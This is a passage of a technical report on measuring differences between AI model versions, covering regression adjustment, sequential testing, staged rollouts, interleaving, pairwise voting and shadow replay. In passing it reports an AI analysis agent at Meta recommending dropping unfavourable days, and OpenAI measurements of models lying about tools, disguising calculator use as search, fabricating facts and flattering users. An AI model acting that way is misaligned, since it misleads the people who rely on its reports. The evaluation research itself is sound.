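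The adjusted estimate is unbiased if the treatment leaves the average of Z unchanged. If the treatment changes that average by Δ, the bias is −γΔ. A mediator, which is a variable that carries part of the treatment's effect to the outcome, fails this condition, so subtracting it removes part of the effect from the estimate.

Lin and Crespo applied the method to purchases in 29 Etsy experiments. They tested whether each candidate variable differed between the arms, pooled the evidence across the experiments, and kept 23 that showed no clear difference. These 23 reduced the remaining variance by at least as much as CUPAC's 117 pre-experiment covariates had reduced the original variance. Lin and Crespo warn that passing such a test doesn't prove that the treatment doesn't affect a variable, and they recommend combining the test with knowledge of the product. Including a variable that the treatment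 affects biases the result, which is worse than the precision lost by leaving out a safe one.

The bias can be large even when the balance test detects no shift. Suppose Z has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, and the new version shifts the average of Z by 1.96 standard errors. A balance test at the 5% level would miss this shift half the time. The resulting bias would be about 1.9 times the standard error of the adjusted estimate. If the new version had no effect on the outcome, the adjusted result would still be significant about 48% of the time, instead of 5%. Pooling past experiments helps identify variables that treatments regularly change, but a new language model may well affect a variable that 29 changes to a shopping site did not.

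Airbnb's approach, described by Deng, Hagar and colleagues, uses more information about the treatment itself. In 25 tests of new search rankings, the company calculated what both the old and the new ranking would have shown for each search. If both placed a listing in nearly the same position, a booking of that listing was probably unrelated to the treatment, so the analysts could remove it as noise. The number of significant results rose from 4 to 8. The removed bookings had contributed about five times as much noise as the rest, but their true effects varied less than a seventh as much. Removing them probably also removed some real effect, so the method adds a small bias but greatly reduces noise. A chatbot company could look for similar overlap by running both versions on the same prompt, although two replies are harder to match than two positions in a list.

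The topic and wording of the first prompt a user writes after assignment can usually serve as covariates, even for new users, because the user has not yet seen anything from the assigned version. This requires the product to look the same in both arms until the user presses send. If the treatment arm shows the new model's name, or suggests prompts that the new model wrote, the treatment may already have influenced the first prompt. The first prompt of a second conversation is not a safe covariate, because by then the user has read replies from the assigned version.

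The benefit of adjusting for the topic of the first prompt depends on how well the topic predicts the model's behaviour. Suppose 10% of users open by asking for an opinion on their own work, and the model flatters 10% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. Adjusting for whether the user asked for such an opinion removes about 6% of the variance in flattery across first replies.

### When the adjustment removes the effect

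Later prompts are among the best predictors of how a model behaves, but adjusting for them is unsafe because the model can affect what people write. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly people change their prompts in response to a model. The researchers asked 1,893 people to recreate a target image in at least ten attempts within 25 minutes. They randomly gave each person either the image generator DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote in response to DALL-E 3. These people were competing for a bonus and could see at once how close each image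 was, so chatbot users may adapt less or more slowly.

An invented example shows how the adjustment can hide a real effect. A new chatbot version tends to end its replies by inviting users to share something they have made. As a result, 30% of later prompts in the treatment arm ask for an opinion on the user's own work, compared with 20% in the control arm. Both versions flatter the user in 40% of replies to such prompts and in 5% of replies to other prompts. The overall flattery rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12% in the control arm and 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5% in the treatment arm, so the new version increases the flattery users receive by 3.5 percentage points.

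Suppose the analyst adjusts for whether each later prompt asks for an opinion. The slope γ is 0.35, the difference between the two rates of flattery, and the imbalance Δ is 10 points. The bias is −0.35 × 10 = −3.5 points, so the adjusted effect is zero. This is the correct difference between the two versions' responses to the same kind of prompt, but it is the wrong estimate of the effect of releasing the new version. A larger experiment would only make the analyst more certain of that wrong estimate.

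Adjusting for conversation length causes similar trouble. If a new version solves problems in fewer turns, users may see fewer false statements because they read fewer replies, and the adjustment would remove this benefit. It would also compare different kinds of users. With the new version, the people still talking after ten turns are mostly those with hard problems, while with the old version they include people with easy problems that the model failed to solve. The new version's long conversations could then contain more errors because the questions are harder, even if the model is no worse.

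Some chatbots also store memories, which are notes about a user that carry over from one conversation to the next. Memories from before the test are as safe to use as any other part of the user's history. Those stored during the test mix that history with the effects of the treatment, because the assigned version influences what users say or what gets saved. The company therefore needs a copy of each user's memories from the moment of assignment.

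## Can results be watched as they arrive without raising false alarms?

Testing an ordinary p-value against a 5% threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate only if the analyst checks it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Live experiments rarely run that way, because new data arrive every hour, the dashboard shows the current p-value, and a team that suspects a new model is harming users has good reason to stop early. But if the team stops whenever the p-value drops below 5%, it will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

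### How repeated looks add up

Suppose two versions are equivalent and the analyst checks for a difference at the 5% level halfway through the test and again at the end. The chance of at least one false alarm is 8.3%. It would be 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% if the two looks used separate data, but the second look includes the data from the first, so the two results tend to agree. Peter Armitage and colleagues worked out such figures in 1969, and the table gives them for equally spaced looks at the 5% level.

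| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |

Checking the results once a day for two weeks gives a false alarm rate of about 22%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that continuous monitoring can more than double the error rate within 10,000 samples, and that the rate reaches 100% if the test never ends. As data accumulate, the estimate settles down, but the estimate divided by its standard error keeps fluctuating. The largest swings in this ratio grow very slowly without limit, so it eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

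Software that makes it easier to look at results makes this problem worse. At Meta, experimenters can ask an AI agent to fetch and analyze their results. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that some users asked the agent to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and that in a number of sessions the agent itself recommended removing unfavourable days. Meta now audits finished sessions for such searches and for tests that someone extended after seeing the results. The methods below correct for looking at one metric many times as data accumulate, but not for choosing which days to count.

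### Planning the looks in advance

In a group sequential test, the analyst plans a limited number of looks and uses a stricter threshold at each. Spotify's *What is Sequential Testing?* gives the example of looks at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the planned sample.

Pocock's version, from 1977, uses the same threshold every time. With four looks, it is 2.36 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018. O'Brien and Fleming's version, from 1979, starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it at each look, from 4.05 standard errors to 2.86, 2.34 and finally 2.02. A team using it can stop at the first look only if the difference is enormous, but the final threshold is close to the ordinary 1.96. Compared with a single-look test, Pocock's thresholds require a maximum sample about 20% larger to keep 80% power, while O'Brien and Fleming's require one about 2% larger. Pocock's thresholds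 suit a team that mainly wants to catch moderate harm early.

Both versions assume that the looks happen on schedule. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced, relaxes this assumption. The analyst chooses a function that sets how much of the 5% error budget the test may use by the time it has collected a given fraction of the sample. With a straight-line function, a first look at 25% of the sample may use 1.25 percentage points, so the threshold there is p < 0.0125. If the team next looks at 40%, it may use another 0.75 points, and software calculates the threshold at which the chance of a first false alarm at that look is exactly 0.75%. The team can decide when to look as it goes, provided that the results so far don't influence the choice. It still has to fix the maximum sample size in advance.

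### A threshold that holds at every look

Always-valid inference requires neither a schedule for checking results nor a maximum sample size. Its error rates hold however often the analyst looks and whenever the test stops. Johari and colleagues based their version on the mixture sequential probability ratio test and built it into a commercial testing platform in 2015.

Let d be the observed difference between the arms after n users in each, and V/n its variance, so that V is 2σ² in the notation of the sample-size rule. For any particular effect θ, the likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the data are if the true effect is θ than if it is zero. With large samples it is

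exp[n(θd − θ²/2)/V].

The analyst doesn't know which θ to test, so the method averages this ratio over a bell curve of possible effects, centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The average, the mixture likelihood ratio, is

Λ = √(V/(V + nτ²)) × exp[n²τ²d²/(2V(V + nτ²))].

The test rejects the hypothesis of no effect as soon as Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

If the versions are equivalent, the chance that Λ ever reaches the threshold of 20 is at most 5%, even with a look after every user. This is because Λ then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Its expected value after the next user is always its present value. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, and quit on reaching it, they would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game without borrowing.

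The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the largest Λ so far (or 1, if Λ has never exceeded 1). It never rises as the test goes on. An analyst who stops at any moment and compares it with 5% has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The same test gives an interval. The analyst repeats it for every possible true effect, not just zero, and keeps the effects that it doesn't reject. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, study such sequences of intervals. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true effect at every look, whereas ordinary intervals offer 95% at each look taken separately. Writing r for nτ²/V, the interval extends

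√[((1 + r)/r) × (2 ln(1/α) + ln(1 + r))]

standard errors to either side of the estimate. This is Howard and colleagues' normal mixture boundary, rewritten in standard errors.

For an A/B test, these formulas assume that averages follow a bell curve, and they use an estimate of V. Howard and colleagues pointed out that the commercial method lacked a rigorous justification for this. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) later supplied the theory for large samples. The first look should therefore wait until each arm has enough users, which may be a large number if the metric is very skewed.

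### The price of looking at any time

At r = 10, where nτ² = 10V, the formula gives an interval half-width of √(1.1 × (5.99 + 2.40)) = 3.04 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look. In the invented test with 10,000 users per arm and an estimate of 1.5 points, the interval becomes −0.6 to 3.6 instead of 0.1 to 2.9. To match the single-look width, the company would need (3.04/1.96)² = 2.4 times the data, or about 24,000 users per arm.

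A normal mixture can't make the interval much narrower than this. The interval extends 3.66 standard errors at r = 1, 3.27 at r = 100, and 3.59 at r = 1,000. The analyst therefore chooses τ to make the interval narrowest around the sample size that matters most, and the interval widens only slightly if the test runs ten times as long. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, a tenfold error in τ lengthened tests by less than 5% on average. Howard and colleagues used a different mixture to keep the interval less than twice the ordinary width over a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

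The threshold is stricter partly because it protects against false alarms at sample sizes the test will never reach. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) lowers it by limiting the guarantee to a window between a first and a last sample size, within which the analyst can look at any time. If the sample grows tenfold over the window, a constant threshold is about 2.84 standard errors. The table compares the designs at the 5% level.

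| Design | Standard errors either side at the end | Data needed for equal width |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 1.96 | 1 |
| Four looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 2.02 | 1.07 times |
| Four looks, Pocock | 2.36 | 1.45 times |
| Any time in a tenfold window | 2.84 | 2.1 times |
| Any time, no end date | 3.04 at best | 2.4 times |

The width matters less to a team that only wants to detect an effect, because a large effect can end the test early. Johari and colleagues compared run lengths in over 40,000 experiments on the commercial platform. The sequential test was sometimes shorter than a fixed test designed for exactly the effect each experiment went on to show, but it could take two to three times as long. No team knows the effect that precisely beforehand, and when the fixed test's assumed effect was off by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter. The comparison treats each experiment's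 observed effect as the true one, so it is only a rough guide.

Spotify's *What is a Peeking Problem?* recommends group sequential tests when the company can estimate the maximum sample size, because they have more power, and always-valid inference when it can't. By that advice, a model test with a planned end date should use a group sequential test, while ongoing monitoring of a service that changes every week should use always-valid inference because it has no natural maximum sample size.

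Some testing platforms offer Bayesian analysis as another way to permit peeking, but whether it controls false alarms depends on the stopping rule. According to Spotify, the default on almost every such platform is to treat all effects as equally plausible beforehand and stop when the probability that one version is better passes a threshold. This rule has the same false-alarm rate as peeking at ordinary p-values. Stopping on a Bayes factor does control false alarms. The mixture likelihood ratio Λ is a Bayes factor whose prior is the bell curve of effects.

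### Users who keep talking

The sequential tests above assume that each new observation comes from a new user whose outcome is complete. But a chatbot user who joined on Monday is still adding conversations on Thursday, and may behave differently by then. If the metric uses everything each user has done so far, earlier users' values change between looks, and the results at different looks are no longer related in the way the thresholds assume. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports a small simulation in which standard sequential tests on such open-ended metrics had inflated false-alarm rates.

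One remedy is to measure every user over the same length of time, such as the first three days after assignment, and add the user to the analysis only when that window closes. Each user's outcome then never changes once it is in the data, but with a three-day window every alarm comes at least three days late.

### Netflix: eleven seconds instead of half an hour

Netflix gives a new version of its app to a small random group before releasing it to everyone, and compares that group with another random group on the old version. Engineers call this a canary test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how developers kept rerunning tests designed to be run once, and how Netflix replaced them with sequential tests.

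The new tests compare whole distributions, not just averages. A small delay before a video starts hardly bothers someone with a fast connection, but it may drive away someone who already waits a long time. An average can hide a change in the longest waits. The tests draw a confidence band around the distribution in each arm and raise an alarm when the bands stop overlapping at any point.

In one canary test, the new version made videos start more slowly, and the p-value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. The estimated increase in median delay then ranged from 11 to 255 milliseconds, so Netflix knew there was a problem well before it knew how large it was. In another test, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the tests used previously would have taken 30 minutes or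 longer. Netflix chose these two cases to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it misses a fault.

An always-valid test might never end if nothing is wrong, so Lindon and colleagues let the developer set a tolerance and stop the test once the whole confidence band lies within it. Stopping this way takes far more data than catching a serious bug. By their formula, a test with a 1% significance level and a tolerance of one percentage point at every point of the distribution may need about 1.5 million observations per arm before it can stop.

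Adjusting for users' earlier behaviour helps here too. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) combines regression adjustment with always-valid inference. In data from a streaming canary test, the adjustment clearly shortened the time to detection.

### Releasing a new model in stages

A company can release a new model in the same way, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, with a control arm also chosen at random at each stage. How quickly the company can stop the release depends on how soon the data for each metric arrive.

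Failed requests, slow replies, empty replies and text in the wrong language show up in the logs within seconds. Thumbs-down ratings and requests to regenerate a reply take minutes or hours to appear. Flattery and false statements can be measured once a judge model has labelled the conversations, so they can trigger an early stop only if the labelling keeps pace with the rollout. Measuring the share of users who return the following week takes at least a week, and detecting novelty effects (changes that fade as users get used to a version) takes longer.

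Suppose 0.5% of users in the control arm get a failed reply on their first request, and a new model doubles this to 1%. The company has tuned its test to be most precise at around 100,000 users per arm. The expected difference crosses the always-valid threshold at about 8,500 users per arm, so stopping there spares more than 90,000 people the worse model. A test for a small increase in a rare behaviour can't stop this early. By the report's earlier calculation, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.05% of users takes about 630,000 users per arm if the results are checked only once. An always-valid test would need up to about 1.2 million per arm, and most of those in the treatment arm would be given the new model before any alarm.

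For slow metrics, the number of people exposed depends mainly on how fast the company enrols users. If it adds 10,000 users a day to the treatment arm and measures returns after seven days, 70,000 people have the new model before the first result comes in. No statistical method can shorten that wait, so the company can limit exposure only by enrolling fewer users until the week is over.

Monitoring many metrics again raises the problem of multiple comparisons. Johari and colleagues show that the Bonferroni correction still works with always-valid p-values, whatever the stopping time. Correcting for 12 guardrail metrics raises the threshold for Λ from 20 to 240 and widens the interval at r = 10 from 3.04 to 3.83 standard errors. A company might therefore reserve early stopping for a few serious harms and judge the other metrics once, at the planned end.

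The analyst also has to compare users who joined at the same time. If the treatment share rises from 1% on Friday to 50% on Saturday, most treatment users joined on Saturday, while most control users joined on Friday. Pooling them would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the weekend. The analyst can avoid this by calculating the difference for each day separately and then averaging the differences.

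### Three bugs at Anthropic

A model can also get worse after release without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this happened to its Claude language models in August and September 2025.

On August 5, Anthropic's systems began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 to how the company spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used the coding assistant Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

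The other two bugs came from changes deployed in late August. One occasionally assigned high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, which put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and obvious errors in code. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests either bug affected.

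Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had deployed changes to small canary groups first. The evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

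An A/B test between two model versions could easily have missed the routing error too. If both arms had sent the same share of requests to the wrong servers, both would have got worse and the difference between them would have stayed the same. To detect the error, the company would have needed a control arm on servers isolated from such changes.

Suppose, as an invented example of such a comparison, that Anthropic had sent 1,000 test prompts an hour through the live system and another 1,000 through isolated servers. Suppose also that replies failed an automatic check 10% of the time normally and 40% of the time on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the live system's failure rate would rise by only 0.24 percentage points. An always-valid test would need about 480,000 prompts per arm for an 80% chance of detecting this. That would take 20 days, and the error stayed at about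 that level for 24 days. With 16% misrouted, the failure rate would rise by 4.8 points, and the same test would raise an alarm after about six hours.

The stray characters would have been easier to catch, because software can count Thai characters in replies to English prompts without a judge model. Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process and plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The faulty shortcut would have been harder to catch, because it failed only with certain model configurations and groupings of requests, and a test would have had to run prompts under those conditions.

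Even a quick alarm would not have revealed the cause. The shortcut bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Engineers still needed examples of bad replies, and some of the most useful came from users who reported exactly what had gone wrong.

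## Can two models be compared on the same request?

In an A/B test, the two versions answer different people who want different things. CUPED removes only the part of this variation that users' earlier behaviour predicts. Search engineers avoided most of it by having both versions answer the same search and letting one person choose among the results.

### Merging two rankings into one list

This method is called interleaving. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a form called team-draft interleaving, so called because it resembles two captains picking teams. Suppose the old ranking algorithm orders an area's listings A, B, C, D, E and the new one orders them B, C, A, F, G.

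1. A coin flip decides which ranker goes first on this page. Say it is the old one.
2. Each ranker puts forward its highest listing that is not yet on the page. The old ranker's is A and the new ranker's is B. They differ, so both go on the page, A above B, and the software records which ranker supplied each.
3. Both rankers now put forward C. It goes on the page, but neither ranker gets credit for it.
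4. The old ranker puts forward D. The new ranker's next choice, A, is already on the page, so it puts forward F.

The user sees A, B, C, D, F. If the coin had landed the other way, the user would have seen B, A, C, F, D. People tend to pick listings near the top, so the coin flip gives both rankers the same chance of getting the higher place in each pair.

A booking of F counts as a win for the new ranker, a booking of D counts as a win for the old one, and a booking of C counts for neither. People often look at a listing several times before booking, so Airbnb credits the booking to every search that showed the listing during the experiment. Analysts then count how many users gave the new ranker more wins and how many gave the old one more. If the rankers are equally good, the two counts should differ only by chance, so the test is the same as checking whether a coin is fair. Search engines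 can run the same test using clicks instead of bookings.

In an A/B test, the result depends on how many people in each arm book at all, which has more to do with their travel plans than with the ranking. Interleaving only measures which ranker supplied the listing that someone booked. People who book nothing add no noise, and the habits of those who do book affect both rankers alike. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) shows that interleaving makes fewer errors than A/B testing when users' decisions to leave the list depend on how relevant the items are. For example, someone who stops at the first good listing might have booked something from either ranker's list. An A/B test would record one booking either way, while interleaving records which ranker supplied it.

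Airbnb reported needing about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar power. By the sample-size rule, using as much traffic as the A/B test would let it detect an effect about seven times smaller. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) reports a 60-fold gain across ten experiments. DoorDash published a table listing gains of about 100-fold for Netflix, 10- to 50-fold for Etsy and 100- to 500-fold for DoorDash itself. These are the companies' own figures for different products, so they don't show which method is best.

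The way the lists are merged can also bias the comparison. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012), in *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation*, used data from two commercial search engines and a search system for scientific papers. They pointed out that an older merging method can favour one ranker when its list is nearly the same as the other's but shifted by one place. Team drafting avoids this bias.

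### When the merged page misleads

Zhang and colleagues compared interleaving with A/B tests for 29 rankers. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 65% to 92%. Noise in the A/B tests probably explains some of the disagreements, but one had a clear cause. A new ranker moved some listings up the page to serve a second goal, and it left bookings unchanged in the A/B test, as intended. The interleaved test merged the results of both rankers into a page that neither would have produced. Users on that page chose the old ranker's more attractive listings over the ones that had been moved up, so the new ranker appeared to do significant harm.

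Airbnb's alternative, counterfactual evaluation, extends its earlier method of comparing a booked listing's positions in the old and new rankings. Each user sees only one ranker's list. If the user books a listing that this ranker placed d places higher than the other ranker did, and d is greater than 2, the ranker receives a credit of 1 − γ^(d − 2), where γ describes how quickly users' attention falls down the page. With γ = 0.9 and d = 7, the credit is 0.41. Analysts compare the credits between the two arms. The most sensitive metric of this kind needed about a hundredth of an A/B test's traffic, and the main one needed about a fifteenth.

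This method has its own flaw, because a ranker that makes better use of clicks can benefit from the other ranker's results. Both rankers use the user's recent clicks, but only one produced the list the user clicked on.

### Two replies and a vote

Search results can be merged because each listing makes sense alone, but the sentences of a chatbot's reply depend on each other. Similarly, a program built from alternate lines of two programs would rarely run. Even if a merged reply made sense, a thumbs-up wouldn't show which version's text the user liked. A company could alternate whole replies within a conversation, but each version would then build on the other's replies.

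The usual way to compare two models on the same request is to show the user both replies and ask which is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023, ranks language models this way. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the more helpful reply. Because the same person judges both replies to the same prompt, differences between people and between prompts matter much less than in an A/B test. If voters prefer the new version 51% of the time, about 19,600 independent votes give an 80% chance of a significant result, and if they prefer it 52% of the time, about 4,900 votes are enough.

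With many models, a plain average of win rates would reward whichever model happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

exp(θᵢ)/(exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

The analyst picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, and θᵢ − θⱼ is the logarithm of the odds that i beats j. If A beats B in two votes out of three, and B beats C in two out of three, each has odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying them gives A odds of 4 to 1 against C, so A should beat C in 80% of votes. Leaderboards often rescale the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, a 51% win rate is a lead of about 7 points.

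Giving each model a single strength implies that the odds of one model beating another don't depend on the kind of request. If model A is better at code and model C at poetry, their ranking depends on what voters ask for, and it can change with the mix of prompts even if neither model changes.

### What else moves a vote

Some voters may favour the reply on the left whatever it contains. If the site places replies at random, this bias moves the result closer to an even split but doesn't favour either version. Suppose 10% of voters always pick the left reply and 60% of the others prefer the new version. The new version then wins 59% of votes.

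Randomizing positions does nothing about length and style, because a version that writes longer replies does so on both sides of the screen. The analyst can add terms to the formula:

log odds = θᵢ − θⱼ + α + β(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ),

where α is the advantage of the left-hand position when i is on the left, and ℓ is the logarithm (base 2) of a reply's length. Suppose a reply twice as long wins 60% of votes when the replies are otherwise equally good, and the new version writes one and a half times as much as the old one. Length alone would then give it about 56% of votes. The analyst can add further terms for headings, lists and bold type.

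The adjusted strengths estimate which version people would prefer if both wrote at the same length. But a longer reply may win because it includes a step the shorter one left out. The adjustment then removes a real improvement, much as adjusting for conversation length does in an A/B test, so it is better to report the result both with and without the adjustment. Like thumbs-up ratings, neither result shows whether people preferred a reply because it was accurate or because it flattered them.

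The votes also come only from people who choose to vote. A company can randomly select the users who see a pair of replies, but it can't make them answer. Suppose 10% of them do, and 60% of these prefer the new version. If only 48% of the other 90% would prefer it, then 49.2% of all the selected users prefer it, and a million more votes from the same kind of people would still give 60%. On a public site, the prompts are self-selected too, because visitors who come to compare models may write questions they would never ask at work.

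### Choosing the best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed Chatbot Arena data covering two million votes and 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above their true strength. Singh and colleagues used simulations and their own private submissions to confirm that picking the best score raises ratings.

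They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had together received less than a third. In their training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a test set of Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. The training result shows how much developers could gain from doing so, but not how much of any company's actual rating came from it.

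Another criticism concerns the Bradley–Terry strengths, which can compare two models that were never paired only through shared opponents. The comparison becomes unreliable if those opponents disappear or if the models answered different mixes of prompts. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as having silently stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

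The team discloses that several of its members work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but recommend a public limit on how many versions each company can test at once, such as three, and the publication of every score.

### One turn out of many

A vote records which of two replies someone preferred within a minute or so of reading them. The voter may not know that a confident statement is false or that a piece of code will fail next week. A voter who sees two replies contradict each other may also check something that a user with only one reply wouldn't.

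Comparing replies one pair at a time can miss faults that develop over many turns. A version might agree a little more readily each time the user repeats a claim, yet each reply may look reasonable next to the alternative. After each vote, the conversation can continue from only one of the two replies, usually the preferred one. A series of votes therefore comes from a conversation shaped by the user's choices between versions, which a product built on one version would not produce.

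### Replaying logged prompts

The company can measure the model's behaviour without asking users to vote. In a shadow replay, it runs both versions on the same logged prompts and never shows the new replies to users. A judge model then labels whether each reply shows a behaviour such as flattery. Setting aside the judge's mistakes, each prompt has one of four results: both versions show the behaviour, neither does, only the new one does, or only the old one does.

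Prompts on which the versions agree contribute nothing to the difference. If b prompts show the behaviour only under the new version and c only under the old one, the estimated change in the rate is (b − c)/n for n prompts. McNemar's test divides the difference by its standard error when the versions are equivalent:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

Suppose the old version flatters in 5.0% of replies and the new one in 5.1%. Both flatter on 4.8% of prompts, only the new one on 0.3%, and only the old one on 0.2%. With 40,000 prompts, b would be about 120 and c about 80, so z would be 40/√200 = 2.83, just above the 2.80 standard errors needed for 80% power. An A/B test with independent conversations would need about 770,000 in each arm to detect the same change, because the 4.8% of prompts on which both versions flatter cancel out in the replay but add noise to both arms of the A/B test. The replay figure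 also assumes independence, with one prompt per user.

Replay's advantage over the A/B test shrinks when the same prompt can produce a flattering reply on one run and not on another. Suppose 10% of prompts invite flattery, and each version flatters on these about half the time. Even with two replies from the same version, one would flatter and the other would not on 5% of all prompts, ten times the 0.5% in the example. Detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points would then take about 390,000 prompts. If instead every prompt had the same 5% chance of a flattering reply, the versions would disagree on about 9.5% of prompts, and replay would need about as many prompts as the A/B test needs conversations per arm.

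The company can generate several replies per prompt and compare each version's average. With ten replies from each version, the example with 390,000 prompts needs 39,000. The total number of replies stays the same, so this doesn't reduce computation. Turning off the randomness would reduce disagreement with less computation, but it would measure a setting that users don't get.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

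OpenAI uses replay to predict how a model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and removed identifying information. They picked a user message at random, kept the conversation up to that point, and had the candidate model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same labels to real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

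Real conversations also look less like a test. GPT-5.2, used as a detector, classified 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional test sets.

The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized the predictions after its release but before looking at the live outcomes. The table shows rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

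| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

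The simulations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the live rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulations got 20 right and the existing tests got 16. The simulations came closer than a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse.

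The simulations beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half. But the researchers could identify these categories only after release, and a no-change forecast is bound to do poorly where large changes happened. The results support replay more as a warning of large shifts than as a measure of small ones.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. The replayed rates should ideally have matched the live ones, but in the worst categories they were far off. The team suspects the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed by OpenAI, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A company comparing two versions should therefore replay both through the same software instead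 of comparing the new version's replay with the old version's live record, so that errors common to both replays can cancel.

Tools make replay harder, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. For coding agents, OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool responses, a detector could no longer reliably distinguish real runs from simulated ones.

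Replay can also miss rare behaviour altogether. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Histories written by the old model

In a replayed conversation, only the last reply comes from the new version. The old version wrote the earlier replies, and the user's later messages respond to those. This can bias the results for every turn after the first, and for the first turn too if the product stores memories.

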